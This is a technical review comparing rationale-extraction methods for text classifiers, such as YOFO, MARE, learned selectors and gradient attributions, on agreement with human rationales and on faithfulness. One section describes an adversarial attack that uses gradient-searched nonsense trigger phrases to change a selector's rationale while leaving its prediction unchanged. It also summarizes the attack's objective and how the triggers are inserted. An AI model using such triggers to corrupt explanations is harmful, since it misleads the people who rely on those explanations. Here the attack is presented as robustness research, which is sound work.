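On beer and hotel reviews, YOFO and MARE agree with human rationales better than almost every learned selector in the published comparisons. How much of this lead comes from deleting tokens is less clear. The evidence for a comparison with gradient-based scores is weaker still, because neither the YOFO paper nor the MARE paper includes such scores.

### Beer and hotel reviews

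The table gives token F1 on the hotel reviews and on the decorrelated beer reviews, where the share of tokens selected was kept close to the share that humans marked. MGR and DR are two-network selectors from 2023. MGR trains several selectors at once so that the predictor receives varied rationales. DR limits how abruptly the predictor's output can change with its input.

| Method | Network | Beer, appearance | Beer, aroma | Beer, palate | Hotel, location | Hotel, service | Hotel, cleanliness |
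|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic selector | Recurrent | 72.3 | 58.1 | 65.5 | 47.1 | 33.5 | 31.6 |
| MGR | Recurrent | 83.7 | 76.5 | 66.6 | 56.2 | 45.7 | 40.7 |
| DR | Recurrent | 84.5 | 77.3 | 67.4 | 57.0 | 47.2 | 41.8 |
| Basic selector | BERT | 82.8 | 73.9 | 63.8 | 48.5 | 35.8 | 45.2 |
| YOFO | BERT | 89.2 | 91.0 | 79.2 | 58.0 | 57.9 | 52.1 |
| MARE | BERT | 92.5 | 92.0 | 82.0 | 63.3 | 56.8 | 50.1 |

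YOFO's lead over DR ranges from 1.0 point on hotel location to 13.7 on beer aroma. MARE scores 1.0 to 3.3 points higher than YOFO on the beer aspects but slightly lower on hotel service and cleanliness. Jiang and colleagues attribute MARE's gains to learning the aspects together, but they don't report results for MARE trained on a single aspect, which would test this. MARE's gates also differ from YOFO's, which could also explain some of the gains.

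The hotel scores are much lower for every method, although YOFO predicts the hotel labels with 98 to 100 per cent accuracy. Jiang and colleagues blame inconsistent human annotations. In one review, the annotator marked only "good location", while YOFO also kept "close to potzdam", which is a good reason to like the location. In another, the annotator marked the concluding remarks about cleanliness, while YOFO kept some of those remarks and specific complaints.

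This accounts for some of the lost precision, but YOFO also missed 40 to 46 per cent of the words that the annotators marked. The target share is partly responsible, because a model that may keep only a tenth of the text has less room for the marked complaint when it also keeps others.

### Correlated beer reviews

Jiang and colleagues also give token F1 for the original beer reviews, in which the ratings for different aspects are correlated:

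| Aspect and share kept | Basic selector | MGR | YOFO | MARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance, 10% | 23.6 | 65.0 | 75.4 | 76.4 |
| Appearance, 20% | 42.0 | 79.8 | 82.2 | 86.6 |
| Aroma, 10% | 37.6 | 62.8 | 77.5 | 78.9 |
| Aroma, 20% | 43.5 | 71.9 | 85.2 | 83.2 |
| Palate, 10% | 24.0 | 61.1 | 67.4 | 77.0 |
| Palate, 20% | 27.8 | 57.3 | 56.0 | 61.5 |

MGR scores higher than YOFO in one case, palate at 20 per cent, by 1.3 points. YOFO finds slightly more of the marked words there (75.4 against 73.1 per cent) but also keeps more unmarked ones. The 1.3-point gap could easily be chance, since MARE's palate score varies by about as much between training runs. At 30 per cent, YOFO scores higher than MGR on all three aspects.

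The correlations hurt the basic selector far more than they hurt YOFO. With about a tenth of the text kept, the basic selector scores 20 to 33 points lower on the correlated reviews than on the decorrelated ones. YOFO loses 4 points on appearance, 2 on aroma and 12 on palate.

Jiang and colleagues attribute this to YOFO's predictions not depending directly on its rationales, which makes it less likely to extract text just because it correlates with the label. That is plausible, but it also means YOFO could predict the appearance rating from words about smell, keep the words about appearance and still get a high token F1.

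### How much of the lead comes from deletion

YOFO and MARE build on BERT, while most of the selectors they beat use small recurrent networks, so the fairest comparison is with the selector that also uses BERT. YOFO leads it by an average of 13 points on the decorrelated beer reviews when both select the share of text that human annotators marked, 11 points when they select a smaller share, and 13 points on the hotel reviews. BERT alone doesn't explain this lead, because the BERT-based selector scores slightly below DR, a recurrent selector, on all three beer aspects.

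Other differences remain besides deletion. YOFO also classifies with the full text in its lower layers, and its gates use hidden states from the middle of the network, while a BERT selector normally uses the last layer. Of the 30 gradual deletion schedules that Jiang and colleagues tried on beer appearance, only 11 scored higher than the 71.2 that their BERT selector reached when selecting a broadly similar share of the text. Deletion beats the selector when it happens at a suitable layer, but often does worse at other layers.

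Many of the baseline scores are also second-hand. Jiang and colleagues ran the BERT selectors themselves but copied the recurrent selectors' scores from earlier papers, and the MARE paper takes its baselines from the YOFO paper. Scores for what is nominally the same system can differ widely between papers:

- On hotel service, the copied score for the basic recurrent selector is 33.5, with 11 per cent of the text kept. Liu and colleagues tuned the same kind of system for their 2025 paper on N2R and got 46.8 with 15 per cent kept. Against that figure, YOFO's lead shrinks from 24 points to 11.
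- For a basic BERT selector on beer appearance, Jiang and colleagues report 71.2 with 14 per cent kept. Liu and colleagues copy a score of 25.2 at 10 per cent from another paper. The smaller share caps F1 at about 70, so it cannot explain most of the difference.

The second case makes YOFO's lead more credible, because Jiang and colleagues evidently compared it with a fairly strong BERT selector. But their BERT version of FR, whose two networks share an encoder, scores only 25.6 on appearance, compared with 82.8 for the recurrent version. Just 24 per cent of the words it kept were marked, compared with 18.5 per cent expected for random words. Jiang and colleagues conclude that sharing an encoder doesn't work with pre-trained models, but unsuitable training settings could produce the same result. Liu and colleagues say that some methods become highly sensitive to such settings with BERT.

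The target share affects the methods' scores more than their ranking. When YOFO keeps only 11 to 13 per cent of the tokens in the beer reviews, its scores on appearance and aroma fall to about 79, still higher than those of every selector tested at a similar share.

The narrow range of data is a bigger limitation. YOFO and MARE have results on only two collections of English reviews, each with two classes and an average length of about 126 to 155 tokens. The human rationales for the beer reviews also mark whole sentences, which suits any method that favours long phrases.

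### Newer selectors and a prompted language model

N2R, the 2025 method that rewards a selector for words producing a long representation vector, uses beer and hotel data with the same label counts as MARE's. Liu and colleagues don't compare it with YOFO or MARE. They do include A2I, which trains the predictor against an attacker, and Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that Meta released in 2024. Token F1 for all of them, alongside YOFO and MARE at their smaller shares, is:

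| Method | Share kept | Beer, appearance | Beer, aroma | Hotel, service | Hotel, cleanliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2I | About 15% | 67.1 | 67.6 | 47.1 | 36.5 |
| N2R | About 15% | 72.7 | 68.7 | 48.6 | 39.8 |
| N2R with label loss | About 15% | 75.2 | 71.3 | 49.5 | 40.4 |
| YOFO | 11–13% | 79.2 | 79.5 | 57.9 | 52.1 |
| MARE | 11–14% | 84.6 | 84.3 | 56.8 | 50.1 |
| Llama, two examples | Not set | 15.7 | 20.6 | 48.3 | 41.1 |
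| Llama, trained on labels | Not set | 60.2 | 59.8 | 53.3 | 39.9 |

The selectors here use recurrent networks, which gives YOFO and MARE an advantage in the comparison. On the beer reviews, however, the difference in the share of text kept puts YOFO at a disadvantage. People marked 18.5 per cent of the text for appearance, while YOFO keeps 13.1 per cent, which limits its F1 to about 83. It reaches 79.2, while N2R reaches 72.7 with a limit of about 89.

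On the hotel reviews, N2R's precision is lower because it keeps 15 per cent of the text, while people marked only about 10 per cent. Recall is more informative here. N2R finds 56.3 per cent of the marked words for service and 53.4 per cent for cleanliness. YOFO finds 57.4 and 54.4 per cent while keeping 21 and 28 per cent less text, respectively. Its advantage on these two aspects therefore doesn't come only from choosing a better length.

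Liu and colleagues prompted the language model with one positive and one negative text, along with their rationales, and asked it to produce a label and a rationale for a new text. In a second approach, they fine-tuned the model on document labels. They didn't limit the length of the rationales because language models are bad at counting words.

Given two examples, Llama matched N2R on the hotel reviews but failed on the beer reviews. Only 15.4 per cent of the words it chose for appearance were marked, which is worse than random choice. In one case, the reviewer had described an orange beer with a creamy head, but the model quoted praise for the beer's balance and aftertaste. After fine-tuning, Llama's selections were precise but incomplete. For hotel service, 77.3 per cent of its chosen words were marked, compared with 58.3 per cent for YOFO, but it found only 40.6 per cent of the marked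 words.

Llama 3.1 8B is small and two years old, so these scores are weak evidence of what the leading models of 2026 could do. A better model might well find the human-marked words more reliably than YOFO. Its quotations still wouldn't explain a different classifier's predictions, so they are most useful as evidence for the label itself.

### Gradient-based scores on the same texts

In their paper on the mask-fitting method MaRC, Brinner and Zarrieß compare several ways of scoring words on ERASER's film reviews. Plain gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and leaving out words all reach a token F1 between 43 and 44 in their better versions, and MaRC reaches 47.3.

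These numbers are less impressive when compared with those of a trivial method. People marked 31.4 per cent of the words in these test reviews, so a method that kept every word would have a precision of 31.4 per cent, a recall of 100 per cent and an F1 of about 48. Mean average precision is more useful here because it measures how well a method ranks marked words above unmarked ones, without a cut-off. MaRC gets 46.9 and leaving out words gets 44.8, while the gradient-based methods get at most 39.6.

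Brinner and Zarrieß later added learned selectors in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*. The paper covers the film reviews and 750 annotated abstracts from invasion biology, in which the classes are ten hypotheses that a study might address. One of its measures keeps exactly as many words in each text as people marked there, which removes the problem with length. Token F1 on this measure, multiplied by 100, is:

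| Method | Film reviews | Biology abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 31.2 | 22.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 37.1 | 31.8 |
| Leaving out words | 37.7 | 29.4 |
| Shapley value sampling | 42.6 | 32.0 |
| MaRC | 42.3 | 35.1 |
| Basic selector | 50.8 | 27.0 |
| A2R | 48.6 | 26.4 |
| Self-trained single model | 54.4 | 41.6 |
| Model trained on human marks | 62.6 | 50.9 |

The basic selector beats integrated gradients by 14 points on film reviews but trails it by 5 on the abstracts. This is probably partly because an abstract can belong to several classes, as Brinner and Zarrieß point out, but CAR, a selector that gives each class its own rationale, scores only 28.0 on them. A2R also classifies the abstracts much less accurately than an ordinary classifier, so its selector had a worse predictor to learn from.

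Gradient-based scores do especially badly at finding whole passages. On overlap between extracted and human-marked spans, integrated gradients score about 1 out of 100 on both datasets, while the self-trained model, which has a built-in preference for long phrases, scores about 19. The isolated words that gradient-based scores pick out, even when correct, would be less useful to a reader who wants a sentence to check.

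Brinner and Zarrieß trained a network to imitate MaRC's masks, and its masks matched human rationales better than MaRC's did, by 11 points on film reviews and 5 on the abstracts. They suggest that a network trained on many texts doesn't reproduce the oddities of each fitted mask. YOFO's shared gates may benefit in the same way.

Neither YOFO nor MARE appears in these comparisons. YOFO beats the basic selector on beer and hotel reviews, and the basic selector beats gradient-based scores on film reviews, so YOFO would probably also beat gradient-based scores on other two-class reviews. The results on the abstracts show why this reasoning shouldn't extend to every kind of text. The basic selector is also an unstable baseline. It scores 50.8 on film reviews here, but Liu and colleagues copy a score of 24.1 for a version that keeps 20 per cent of the text.

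### Predictive words and evidence

A method that learns only from document labels can find the most predictive words and still not match human rationales. Pruthi, Dhingra and colleagues illustrate this in *Weakly- and Semi-supervised Evidence Extraction* (2020) with the sentence "A horror movie that lacks cohesion." In a large collection of film reviews, "horror" predicts a negative label because horror films tend to get lower ratings. No expert would mark it as the reason this review is negative, because the evidence is "lacks cohesion".

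Training would push YOFO's gates to keep "horror", and more labelled reviews wouldn't fix this, because the word really does correlate with the label. Decorrelating the beer reviews removes much of this problem between aspects, so they are an unusually favourable test for label-only training.

Pruthi and colleagues therefore add a small number of human marks. Their system uses BERT to classify the text and a second component to tag each token as evidence or not, taking neighbouring tags into account. Both share BERT's parameters. They had labels for 25,000 film reviews for training and marks for another 1,200. They also tested the system on detecting propaganda in sentences from news articles:

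| Training | Token F1, film reviews | Token F1, propaganda |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only, highest attention weights | 27.7 | 27.4 |
| Human marks only | 42.6 | 39.1 |
| Labels and human marks | 45.4 | 41.5 |

On film reviews, adding marks to the labels improves F1 by 18 points, while adding labels to the marks improves it by only 3. Classification accuracy is almost the same with the marks (93.3 per cent) as without them (93.1 per cent). With more than about 100 marked texts, the combined system was clearly better than the best label-only method that Pruthi and colleagues tried.

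Models trained only on labels can match human rationales better than attention weights do. In Brinner and Zarrieß's comparison, the best label-only model is only 8 points behind a model trained on human rationale marks on film reviews, and 9 points behind on the abstracts. The film-review gap may understate the benefit of marks, because the model trained on them learned from much sparser rationales than those it was tested against. Annotators marked 7.2 per cent of the words in the training reviews but 31.4 per cent in the test reviews.

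Pruthi and colleagues also let the tagger use the predicted label, so that "brilliant", for example, is more likely to count as evidence in a positive review than in a negative one. This raised F1 by 0.9 points on film reviews but not at all on propaganda, where the predicted labels were often wrong. When the tagger was given the correct labels instead, F1 on propaganda rose by 3.5 points.

### Longer texts

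A single label gives less guidance per word as texts get longer. Bujel, Caines and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the Needle in a Haystack*, studied this with Longformer, a transformer that can process long documents because most tokens attend to only part of the text. They used film reviews and trained on document labels, with human marks only for testing:

| Method | Token F1, positive reviews | Token F1, negative reviews |
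|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Longformer, highest attention weights | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| Longformer, ranked token scores | 14.1 | 19.6 |
| RoBERTa, one sentence at a time | 25.5 | 27.3 |

Longformer's attention weights match human rationales no better than random scores do, although the model classifies the reviews with an F1 above 94. The method in the third row adds a score for every token. Training pushes the highest scores towards the document's label and all the others towards zero. An earlier version trained only the highest and lowest scores in each text, so most tokens got no training signal.

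The best method runs RoBERTa separately on each sentence and combines the tokens only afterwards, so information from one sentence can't reach another sentence's tokens before the model scores them. Its classification F1 is 3 to 4 points lower than that of Longformer's attention method, but its token scores are far more useful. On essays by language learners, few of which exceed 512 tokens, processing sentences separately had no clear advantage over Longformer with ranked scores, which suggests that length is part of the problem.

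These results raise a concern about YOFO, which mixes information across the whole text for nine layers before deleting any tokens. By then, a token's hidden state in a long document could contain information from many unrelated sentences. The tests of YOFO and MARE don't show whether this is a problem, because the reviews are short and MARE cuts off every input at 256 tokens.

### Disagreement between annotators

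Token F1 treats one set of human marks as correct, but people often mark different words. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, measured this disagreement on two collections of social media posts annotated for hate speech or offensive language. They divided the number of words both annotators marked by the number either marked. This overlap averaged 0.35 on the English posts and was 0.67 on the Portuguese posts, which two experts annotated.

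An overlap of 0.35 corresponds to a token F1 of about 52, and 0.67 to about 80. These are roughly the scores one annotator would get if another's marks were treated as correct. YOFO's scores of 52 to 58 on hotel reviews are therefore about as good as a second annotator's on the English posts. A second annotator would likely score higher on hotel reviews, though, because people probably disagree less about what makes a bathroom dirty than about what makes a post hateful.

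The scores also depend on how researchers merge several people's marks. Suppose three people read "filthy sheets smelled". The first marks "filthy", the second "filthy sheets" and the third "sheets smelled". A majority vote keeps "filthy sheets", while the union of all marks keeps the whole phrase. A method that extracts "filthy sheets" scores 100 against the majority and 80 against the union. A method that extracts all three words scores 80 against the majority and 100 against the union.

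Muscato and colleagues tested different ways of merging the human marks used for training. One of their models, which learns to match its attention weights to these marks, had a token F1 of 74.5 on the Portuguese posts with majority marks and 55.6 with the union. On the English posts, it scored 65.1 and 61.2. They also tried soft labels and marks that preserve how many annotators chose each class and word. The best scores with these were 65.5 on the Portuguese posts and 68.1 on the English ones.

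Muscato and colleagues conclude that such graded marks generally improve agreement with people. Their results support this for the English posts, where annotators disagree more, but majority marks work better on the Portuguese ones. They used a single random seed, so the small differences may not appear with other seeds. The 19-point gap between majority and union marks is larger than YOFO's lead over DR on any aspect of the beer or hotel reviews.

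## Faithfulness compared

There is far less evidence on faithfulness than on agreement with human rationales. The YOFO and MARE papers report neither sufficiency nor comprehensiveness, and the studies that compare learned selectors with gradient-based and erasure scores include neither model. Those studies are still useful, partly because they show how much faithfulness scores depend on how researchers remove text.

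### The retraining test for YOFO

Jiang and colleagues ran one experiment relevant to YOFO's faithfulness. In the retraining test on beer appearance, a new BERT model given only YOFO's rationales was 86.8 per cent accurate, 10.9 points better than always guessing the more common class. This shows that the rationales are informative, but not that YOFO relied on them.

The experiment also lacks two controls. One is a BERT model trained on the same number of random tokens, which would show how much of the 10.9-point gain over guessing comes from choosing the right words. The other is a model trained on the text that YOFO dropped. If that model did as well as one trained on full reviews, the rationale would be one of several sets of words that could support the label.

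The deletion schedules are some indirect evidence that YOFO uses words outside its rationales. The three schedules that delete over layers 1–3 average 88.0 per cent accuracy on the validation reviews, and the three that delete over layers 10–12 average 89.8. The late schedules also have poor token F1 scores, so their high accuracy is hard to explain unless the classification token has already gathered information from words that the gates later drop. YOFO's default schedule does all its deletion at layer 10, so it probably has the same problem to some degree.

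Jiang and colleagues report only token F1 and accuracy for MARE. They also use only these two measures to argue for hard deletion over attention masking, so hard deletion's effect on faithfulness is unknown.

### Training a model on the faithfulness measures

*UNIREX* (2021), by researchers at the University of Southern California and Meta AI, put sufficiency and comprehensiveness directly into the training objective:

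total loss = label loss + α × faithfulness loss + β × plausibility loss

The faithfulness loss is low when the classifier stays confident given only the rationale and loses confidence when the rationale is removed. The plausibility loss compares the extractor's scores with human annotations. The extractor can be a separate language model or share an encoder with the classifier.

On five datasets, the best version of dynamic token deletion beat the strongest earlier methods by an average of 32.9 per cent on normalized relative gain. This measure combines faithfulness, plausibility and classification performance, so readers can infer little from the figure about faithfulness alone.

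The faithfulness loss also changes the classifier. Suppose the classifier relies on "filthy" but the extractor marks "sheets". Training can improve the score either by teaching the extractor to mark "filthy" or by teaching the classifier to lose confidence whenever "sheets" is missing. In the second case, the classifier has learned how to respond to a missing word, which may have little to do with how it handles an intact review.

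### Selectors, gradients and erasure on the same texts

*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* gives the broadest comparison. For every method, it ranks the words of a text, removes or keeps the top 5 to 95 per cent in steps of 5, and averages the results. It uses the probability of the correct class, whereas ERASER uses that of the predicted class. Its scores aren't comparable with ERASER's. On film reviews, random word scores get a comprehensiveness of 0.238 here and 0.058 in ERASER, probably largely because ERASER removes at most half the text.

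| Method | Film reviews, sufficiency | Film reviews, comprehensiveness | Biology abstracts, sufficiency | Biology abstracts, comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.227 | 0.238 | 0.194 | 0.191 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.049 | 0.484 | 0.030 | 0.538 |
| Leaving out words | −0.021 | 0.569 | 0.078 | 0.352 |
| Shapley value sampling | −0.029 | 0.827 | −0.012 | 0.587 |
| MaRC | 0.036 | 0.478 | 0.040 | 0.459 |
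| Basic selector | −0.024 | 0.210 | −0.052 | 0.367 |
| Selector with complement predictor | 0.003 | 0.354 | 0.017 | 0.472 |
| A2R | 0.109 | 0.320 | 0.128 | 0.338 |
| Self-trained single model | −0.029 | 0.851 | 0.088 | 0.697 |
| Model trained on human marks | 0.001 | 0.638 | 0.005 | 0.396 |

The basic selector does very well on sufficiency, but its comprehensiveness on film reviews is lower than that of random scores. Adding a complement predictor raises comprehensiveness on both datasets, as expected, since this network is designed to find evidence the selector left out.

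The selector's low comprehensiveness score doesn't contradict its guarantee that the predictor uses only the selected words. Comprehensiveness measures whether the unselected words could have supported the same prediction, and in a long film review they often could. The score is therefore a poor test of which words the predictor used, though it shows how much evidence the rationale leaves out.

The rows also describe different classifiers. Gradient-based and erasure scores explain an ordinary BERT model, while each selector presumably has its own predictor, trained on extracts. Full reviews would differ from that predictor's training data, which may explain why the basic selector's sufficiency is negative. In their earlier paper on MaRC, Brinner and Zarrieß left selectors out partly for this reason, saying that the faithfulness tests don't apply to methods that can't explain an existing model.

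Even so, the table gives reason not to infer faithfulness from agreement with people. On film reviews, the basic selector's token F1 was 14 points higher than that of integrated gradients, but its comprehensiveness was less than half as high. YOFO has a higher token F1 than the selectors, but it could similarly be less faithful than they are.

### How stable the scores are

The MaRC paper scores many of the same methods on the same film reviews, also with BERT:

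| Method | Comprehensiveness, MaRC paper | Comprehensiveness, self-training paper |
|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.518 | 0.478 |
| Leaving out words | 0.415 | 0.569 |
| Integrated gradients, better version | 0.528 | 0.484 |
| LIME | 0.496 | 0.603 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.728 | 0.827 |

MaRC is 0.10 ahead of leaving out words in one paper and 0.09 behind in the other. The later paper uses an updated version of MaRC, and a newly trained classifier could account for some of the remaining difference between the papers. Only Shapley value sampling has a lead too large for this much variation to erase.

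Small choices within a method matter just as much. Brinner and Zarrieß tested two versions of integrated gradients, which appear to differ in whether they take the norm or the sum of each token's values. The two versions scored 0.274 and 0.528 on comprehensiveness, a wider gap than between most methods. Plain gradients and gradient times input scored at most 0.292 on comprehensiveness in any version, with sufficiency no better than 0.132. Almost any new method would look faithful if one of these were the only gradient-based baseline.

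YOFO's contiguity penalty keeps some unimportant words to make rationales easier to read. MaRC's preference for long phrases had little effect on its measured faithfulness, which is mildly encouraging for YOFO. When Brinner and Zarrieß removed the term that creates this preference, comprehensiveness rose only from 0.518 to 0.535, and sufficiency got slightly worse, from 0.028 to 0.036.

### When removal is both the method and the test

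Both leading methods on film reviews have an advantage built into the test. Shapley value sampling scores words by nearly the same changes in output that sufficiency and comprehensiveness measure. Brinner and Zarrieß note this and call its good results unsurprising. The self-trained model learns its masks by blending words with an uninformative embedding such as padding, and the test replaces words with padding. However, unlike *UNIREX*, it doesn't adjust its classifier to the altered texts, so the classifier hasn't learned to produce good faithfulness scores.

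A test of YOFO could be even more circular. If a researcher measures sufficiency by blocking the dropped tokens in layers 10–12, where YOFO already blocks them, p(x) and p(r) come from almost the same computation. Sufficiency is then close to zero even if the gates keep only uninformative tokens, such as commas.

Removing the words from the raw input may instead make the test too hard, because YOFO's first nine layers process only complete reviews during training.

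### What sufficiency captures

A good sufficiency score doesn't require a strong rationale. Consider three negative reviews:

| Review | p(full text) | p(rationale) | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear complaint | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Vague grumbling | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Clear complaint surrounded by praise | 0.70 | 0.95 | −0.25 |

The first two rationales get the same score, although the second provides almost no evidence. The third gets the best score because the rest of the review supports the opposite label.

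In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) propose renaming sufficiency "contextual impact" because it captures what the surrounding text adds or takes away. They studied human rationales on six datasets with four small language models. They reasoned that if good sufficiency meant a rationale was informative, models should find its words easy to identify and should classify better when trained to attend to them. Neither expectation held up. Sufficiency was unrelated to how easily a model identified the words. For BERT, better sufficiency went with larger gains from attention training, but with only six data points, the correlation of −0.49 was far from significant.

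They also compared the 10% of texts with the highest sufficiency scores, which are nominally the worst, to the 10% with the lowest. On the task where attention training helped BERT most, BERT classified the high-scoring texts correctly 62 percentage points more often than the low-scoring ones. The difference was 75 points for GPT-Neo but only 1 point for ModernBERT.

Much of this pattern may follow from how the score is calculated, though Kamp and colleagues take it as evidence that sufficiency reflects the context. Their illustration uses the probability of the correct class. If they did the same throughout, a score of 0.8 requires the full text to give the correct class a probability of at least 0.8, so the prediction must be right. A score of −0.8 requires that probability to be at most 0.2, so the prediction must be wrong. The three reviews above support their conclusion better than this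 correlation does.

Sufficiency scores also depend on the model. With the same texts and human rationales, average sufficiency was positive for BERT on all the tasks but mostly negative for ModernBERT. A YOFO model and a selector built on different encoders could therefore get different scores even if they extracted identical words.

Rationale length also affects faithfulness scores. On a hate-speech dataset with several annotators per post, rationales containing every word that any annotator marked had better sufficiency than rationales containing only the words that all annotators marked, for all four models. Kamp and colleagues suggest that the words that only some annotators marked are useful. But including them also makes the rationales longer, and keeping more text usually brings the prediction closer to the original.

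### Soft perturbation and the amount of text kept

Removing words outright requires a cut-off and produces strange texts. In 2023, Zhao and Aletras introduced soft versions of the two measures, which, as Muscato and colleagues explain, use the continuous scores directly. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, give the calculation for language models. Each token has a score sᵢ between 0 and 1. Its embedding survives with probability sᵢ and otherwise becomes zero. Then:

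soft sufficiency = max(0, D₀ − D(keep)) / D₀

soft comprehensiveness = D(remove) / D₀

D is the Hellinger distance between the output probabilities and those for the original text. D₀ is the distance when every embedding is zero. For D(remove), each token is kept with probability 1 − sᵢ instead. If D₀ is 0.5, D(keep) is 0.1 and D(remove) is 0.4, both measures equal 0.8. Higher values are better for both, whereas lower values are better for ordinary sufficiency.

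Soft sufficiency is flawed because the expected number of surviving words equals the sum of the scores, so a method can do better just by giving every word a higher score. Huang and Chan demonstrate this on film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B. Random scores kept 80 words on average and had a soft sufficiency of 0.132, while integrated gradients kept 18 words and had a soft sufficiency of 0.089. All six established methods in that comparison did worse than random scores.

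Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target share π:

(1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

Here m is the number of tokens. For example, three tokens with scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 have an average score of 0.5. For a target average of 0.3, α is about 2.74 and the scores become 0.75, 0.15 and 0.002. The ranking stays the same, but every method keeps the same expected share of tokens. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve.

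With this correction, all the methods beat random scores on average sufficiency for both Llama and Mistral 7B. On comprehensiveness, however, random scores beat every method on Mistral and every method except Grad-ELLM on Llama for sentences from film reviews. Grad-ELLM, a gradient-based method that Huang and Chan propose in the same paper, has the best average comprehensiveness on both models. Its lead on Llama depends on one reading-comprehension dataset with unusually large values. Without that dataset, Grad-ELLM averages 0.55, slightly below plain attention weights at 0.57.

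The methods mostly beat random scores only when more than half the text remained. Rationales usually keep 10 to 20 per cent of the text, and at that length these tests found no clear advantage over random scores. Huang and Chan leave open whether the methods rank the top words badly or the models simply need more context. Zeroing the embeddings for most of the text also produces very unfamiliar input, so the test itself may partly explain the result.

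Results from Muscato and colleagues suggest that uncontrolled soft measures can reverse a ranking. On the Portuguese posts, they compared a model called SRA, trained on majority marks, with one called MRP, trained on the union of all marks:

| Measure | SRA | MRP |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.454 | 0.218 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | −0.036 | 0.204 |
| Soft comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.430 | 0.606 |
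| Soft sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.108 | 0.082 |

SRA scores better on both ordinary tests, and MRP scores better on both soft ones. MRP spreads its attention almost evenly over the words, while SRA concentrates it on a few. If the even spread means that more words are kept or removed in the soft tests, this is the bias that Huang and Chan describe. Muscato and colleagues don't report how many words each model kept, so this explanation is a guess.

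Huang and Chan also distinguish two ways of running a perturbation test. Dynamic routing recomputes the model's attention weights on the altered text, while fixed routing reuses the weights from the original text, so that only the content of the tokens changes. YOFO's masking resembles fixed routing at layer 10, where the surviving tokens keep their original weights, and dynamic routing in the next two layers. A test that recomputes attention from the first layer therefore differs from the intervention YOFO was trained with.

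### Changing the rationale without changing the prediction

A rationale should also stay reasonably stable when someone adds irrelevant text. Zhang, Kong and colleagues found in *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) that selectors' rationales often do not. They searched for nonsense phrases, called triggers, that change the rationale without changing the prediction. In one beer review, adding "yet coincidentally first as given" left the prediction correct but made the selector choose obviously irrelevant words.

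The search uses the selector's gradients. Starting from an arbitrary token, it repeatedly swaps in nearby words from the vocabulary that minimise

−(change in the token mask) + 0.9 × (change in the prediction)

The attack inserts the same five groups of five trigger tokens at fixed positions in every text. A second version tries to make the selector choose these tokens.

Zhang and colleagues used triggers to attack five selectors on five datasets, and counted only the texts whose predicted class stayed the same. All five were vulnerable. Among the affected beer reviews, the basic selector switched to selecting punctuation or other meaningless tokens in 57.0 per cent, and DR switched to text unrelated to appearance in 48.1 per cent. Neither using BERT nor training on human marks prevented this. Training that protects predictions from attack didn't reliably protect rationales. The triggers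 also worked on selectors they weren't designed for, though less well.

Twenty-five nonsense tokens are a lot to add to a beer review of about 127 tokens, and an attacker needs full access to at least one selector to find them. But the exclusion guarantee holds throughout the attack, which shows that a rationale made up of commas, like the hyphen in the beer review, can be faithful to the predictor and still useless to a reader.

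Zhang and colleagues didn't test YOFO or MARE. A trigger might more easily change YOFO's rationale without changing its prediction, because the classification token has gathered information from the whole review before any gate acts. The consequences would also be worse for YOFO, since the new rationale might have played no part in the prediction.

### A fair test of token deletion

A test that could settle how faithful YOFO is would need to control the encoder, the share kept and the way of removing text, and it would need to check directly whether dropped words still matter. It could run as follows:

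1. **Train comparable models.** Build YOFO, a two-network selector and an ordinary classifier on the same BERT model and the same reviews, with at least five random seeds each. Add copies of the training reviews with random words masked, so that every layer learns to process incomplete text. Also train YOFO without these copies, to find out whether they change its rationales.
2. **Explain the same predictions.** Compute integrated gradients and Shapley values for YOFO's own classifier as well as for the ordinary one. YOFO's rationale and the attribution scores then compete to explain one model. This avoids comparing probabilities from different classifiers.
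3. **Match the share kept in every review.** Let YOFO's gates set the number of tokens for each review, and have every other method keep exactly that many.
4. **Remove text in two places.** First replace words with mask symbols in the raw input and run all twelve layers. Then leave the input intact and block words only in layers 10–12. The second version should measure comprehensiveness alone, by blocking the rationale and letting the dropped words back in, because sufficiency there is close to zero by design.
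5. **Compare with random deletion.** Remove the same number of random tokens, in runs of the same lengths as the rationale's phrases. If removing YOFO's rationale lowers the probability by 0.30 and removing random phrases lowers it by 0.25, most of the effect comes from damaging the text.
6. **Change the dropped words.** Hold the token mask fixed, have a language model fill the dropped positions with other plausible words, and run the model again.

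The last step is the most informative. Suppose YOFO gives a review a 0.90 probability of being negative about cleanliness, with "filthy sheets" as the rationale. If the probability stays near 0.90 when many different fillings replace the dropped words, those words had little influence on the prediction. If it falls to 0.40, the prediction depended on them, even if "filthy sheets" looks convincing. The change must be exactly zero for a selector whose predictor reads only the kept words, so such a selector can be used to check that the test works. A second run that lets the gates choose again would measure how much the dropped words influence the choice of rationale.

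The retraining test would fit into the same design, with new BERT models trained on the rationales, on random phrases of the same length, and on the dropped text.

None of these steps needs human annotation, so the test can use far more reviews than a token F1 comparison can. For beer appearance, the validation set that Jiang and colleagues used for MARE has 2,103 negative reviews, compared with 13 in the annotated set.
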